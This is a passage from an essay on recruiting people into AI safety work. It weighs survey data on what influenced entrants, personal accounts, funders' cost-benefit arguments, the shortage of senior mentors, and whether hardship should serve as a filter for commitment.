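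A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, argued that such programmes exist largely for the best three participants in a group of fifteen, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that a study of borderline applicants would leave out those three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible, but there are exceptions. Marius Hobbhahn, whose conversations with academics showed how alarm could put people off, later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he developed its research agenda and met its first staff.

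### What entrants say moved them

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked each to list, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) published the most common answers.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | People |
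|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Many of the groups and conferences were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord have all warned that AI could end humanity. Between 37 and 61 respondents (11% to 19%) named at least one of the three, depending on how many named more than one. This is some of the most direct evidence that warnings recruit people, and it counts against Holtman's view. Far more people named Yudkowsky than MATS, though MATS was new and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022.

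It is weaker evidence that fear recruits people. Much of Yudkowsky's writing, including a long Harry Potter story, is meant to teach clear thinking. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Kidd told Bergal that they had read the story at school and discovered LessWrong through it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, are long, careful arguments that give the reader a problem to work on. MacAskill and Singer, best known for arguing that people should do more for strangers, had about as many mentions as Bostrom and Ord. That fits the earlier calculation, in which concern for other people, but not fear for one's family, could justify changing career.

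Bergal also collected accounts from nine people now working in or around AI safety. Three mention a book that warned of the danger. Somebody gave Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard. Kidd ranked *The Precipice* second among his influences, because it convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it immediately. He had been studying physics and moving from climate activism towards research on nuclear winter. The book changed both his opinion and his career, which Holtman thought a warning would seldom do.

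None of the nine named fear itself as a main influence. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a safety research group, came closest. He had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be scary, but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a student safety group and made most of his close friends there. He said that without the group he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". His account is consistent with Witte's model, because the danger was already real to Kaufman and the group gave him something to do about it.

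Hobbhahn read about the danger from AI in 2015 and trained for years with safety work in mind, but he only began safety research in 2022, when a grant let him stop worrying about whether it was financially responsible. Nanda had heard the arguments and still nearly took a job at a trading firm. An 80,000 Hours adviser persuaded him to try the work instead of trying to be certain first, and after three internships he felt that "I can help, and I have realistic job options". Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for Coefficient Giving, had worried about human-level AI since high school without knowing that anyone worked on the problem.

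Other people did much of the persuading in these stories. Friends argued with them, older students reminded them to apply, and researchers offered them work after meeting them at a retreat. Portia, a commenter under Ruthenis's essay, had recommended a similar approach to AI researchers, which was to visit them, go to their conferences, learn which terms annoy them, and listen. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. These benefits match, or nearly match, the ordinary motives Ruthenis listed.

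All this evidence comes from people who joined. Nobody knows how many others read *Superintelligence*, became frightened and went back to their jobs, or how many attended a student group twice and found it strange. Asking people what influenced them also encourages them to name books and organisations instead of feelings. Coefficient Giving funded many of the programmes it asked about and found some of its respondents through them, so people may have been more likely to mention those programmes. Most of the nine first came across the subject at school or university, so their stories are weak evidence of how a 45-year-old professor would respond to a warning or to a free place on a retreat.

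### The funder's case and its critics

Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds field-building, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The argument for this spending is that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety nearly doubles what you would have achieved alone. Bergal thinks it is fairly easy to persuade people, because 60% of those surveyed had named a programme or organisation the team funded. On this view, many recent recruits to safety organisations would do more good by building the field than by doing research.

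80,000 Hours makes the same case and cites the same survey. It adds that BlueDot has nearly 1,000 alumni in safety jobs, and that if its courses made each of them only 10% more likely to be there, a team that then had seven people would account for almost 100 careers. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% is an assumption. Thomas-Walters's study would measure the actual figure. The two sources are not independent, because Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours.

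Bergal acknowledges that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating potential allies or giving influence to people who misuse it. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who never got involved are hard to survey. For the same reason, it is hard to count the researchers driven away by an alarming pitch.

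Some of Bergal's readers doubted that more recruits would help. One predicted that about half of those who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Others answered that newcomers can be useful in less than a year, and that most of the field's influence comes from helping people understand what is happening, which does not require being better at research than AI.

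Another reader had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills, and could not see why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. A field-builder replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk, and that talented people often stay out because they underrate themselves. Two successes do not show that most such moves are wise. The homeless charity would also lose an experienced worker, and that loss is not included in any of the programmes' success rates.

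### Too few places

By 2026 some field-builders no longer thought the main shortage was of people convinced of the risk. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so employers hire the few candidates who need hardly any supervision. Employers also expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

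Meanwhile the supply of junior researchers is growing. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, three to four times the number of technical safety workers counted in 2025. Fewer people want to run programmes. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run it attracted only a few qualified candidates. Commenting on Ruthenis's essay in 2022, dkirmani suggested that this might happen because the people most likely to find the arguments about existential risk convincing are technical, and they prefer to help by doing technical work.

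It is less clear whether research jobs are hard to fill. 80,000 Hours says vacancies can draw hundreds of applicants but only a few suitable ones, while Thomas-Walters had seen no public test of the claim that the field is short of talent. It would be easy to check how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and why searches fail.

If the number of places is the limit, a more persuasive message to students, whether frightening or calm, will mostly add applicants who don't get one. MATS already made no offer to 2,077 applicants in a single round. But an experienced researcher who moves into the field can supervise others and so create places. Holtman was writing about researchers and managers, who are now the people the field needs most.

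They are also the people fellowships suit least. *A proposed strategy* points out that it is unreasonable to ask someone established to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no guarantee of work afterwards. It recommends finding such people by their record, inviting them to a short workshop like Praxis, giving a grant to those who decide to move, and matching them with a co-founder or advisers. Other programmes have changed their length or hours. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who cannot leave their jobs or families, and MATS is starting a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

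The proposal allows for the use of fear. It recommends that workshops cover several dangers, since different ones convince different people, in the hope that a guest who is unmoved by alignment may leave "a bit freaked out about smallpox". A grant and personal help with applications would follow. This resembles the combination of warning and plan that worked in the Yale tetanus experiment.

### Obstacles as a test of commitment

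One commenter on the proposal questioned whether making entry easier was a good idea. The commenter argued that people who accept lower pay and an uncertain future to work on safety have shown that they care about it, while a generous grant and a guided path could attract people who care mainly about the grant. The commenter thought hardship was underrated as a filter, and doubted that organisers could tell before a workshop which guests shared the field's aims. The same worry applies to Ruthenis's approach, because someone who joined for the salary and the interesting problems may leave for an AI company that offers more of both.

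The same commenter conceded that family obligations can stop even committed people. A 25-year-old with savings and no children can easily take an unpaid summer, while a 40-year-old with a mortgage, two children and a visa tied to her employer may be unable to. Requiring an unpaid summer therefore selects for youth and money as well as commitment, and it excludes many of the experienced people employers say they cannot find.

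Organisers can test commitment while asking applicants to give up less. TARA involves 14 weeks of part-time work, which is hard to sustain without real interest but doesn't require anyone to resign. BlueDot Impact asks applicants for its *Career Transition Grants* how the money would change the timing, focus or likelihood of their plans. Applicants can exaggerate, but the question at least directs money towards people who would not otherwise move. Selecting for willingness to sacrifice tends to favour people who would move regardless and so least need the help.
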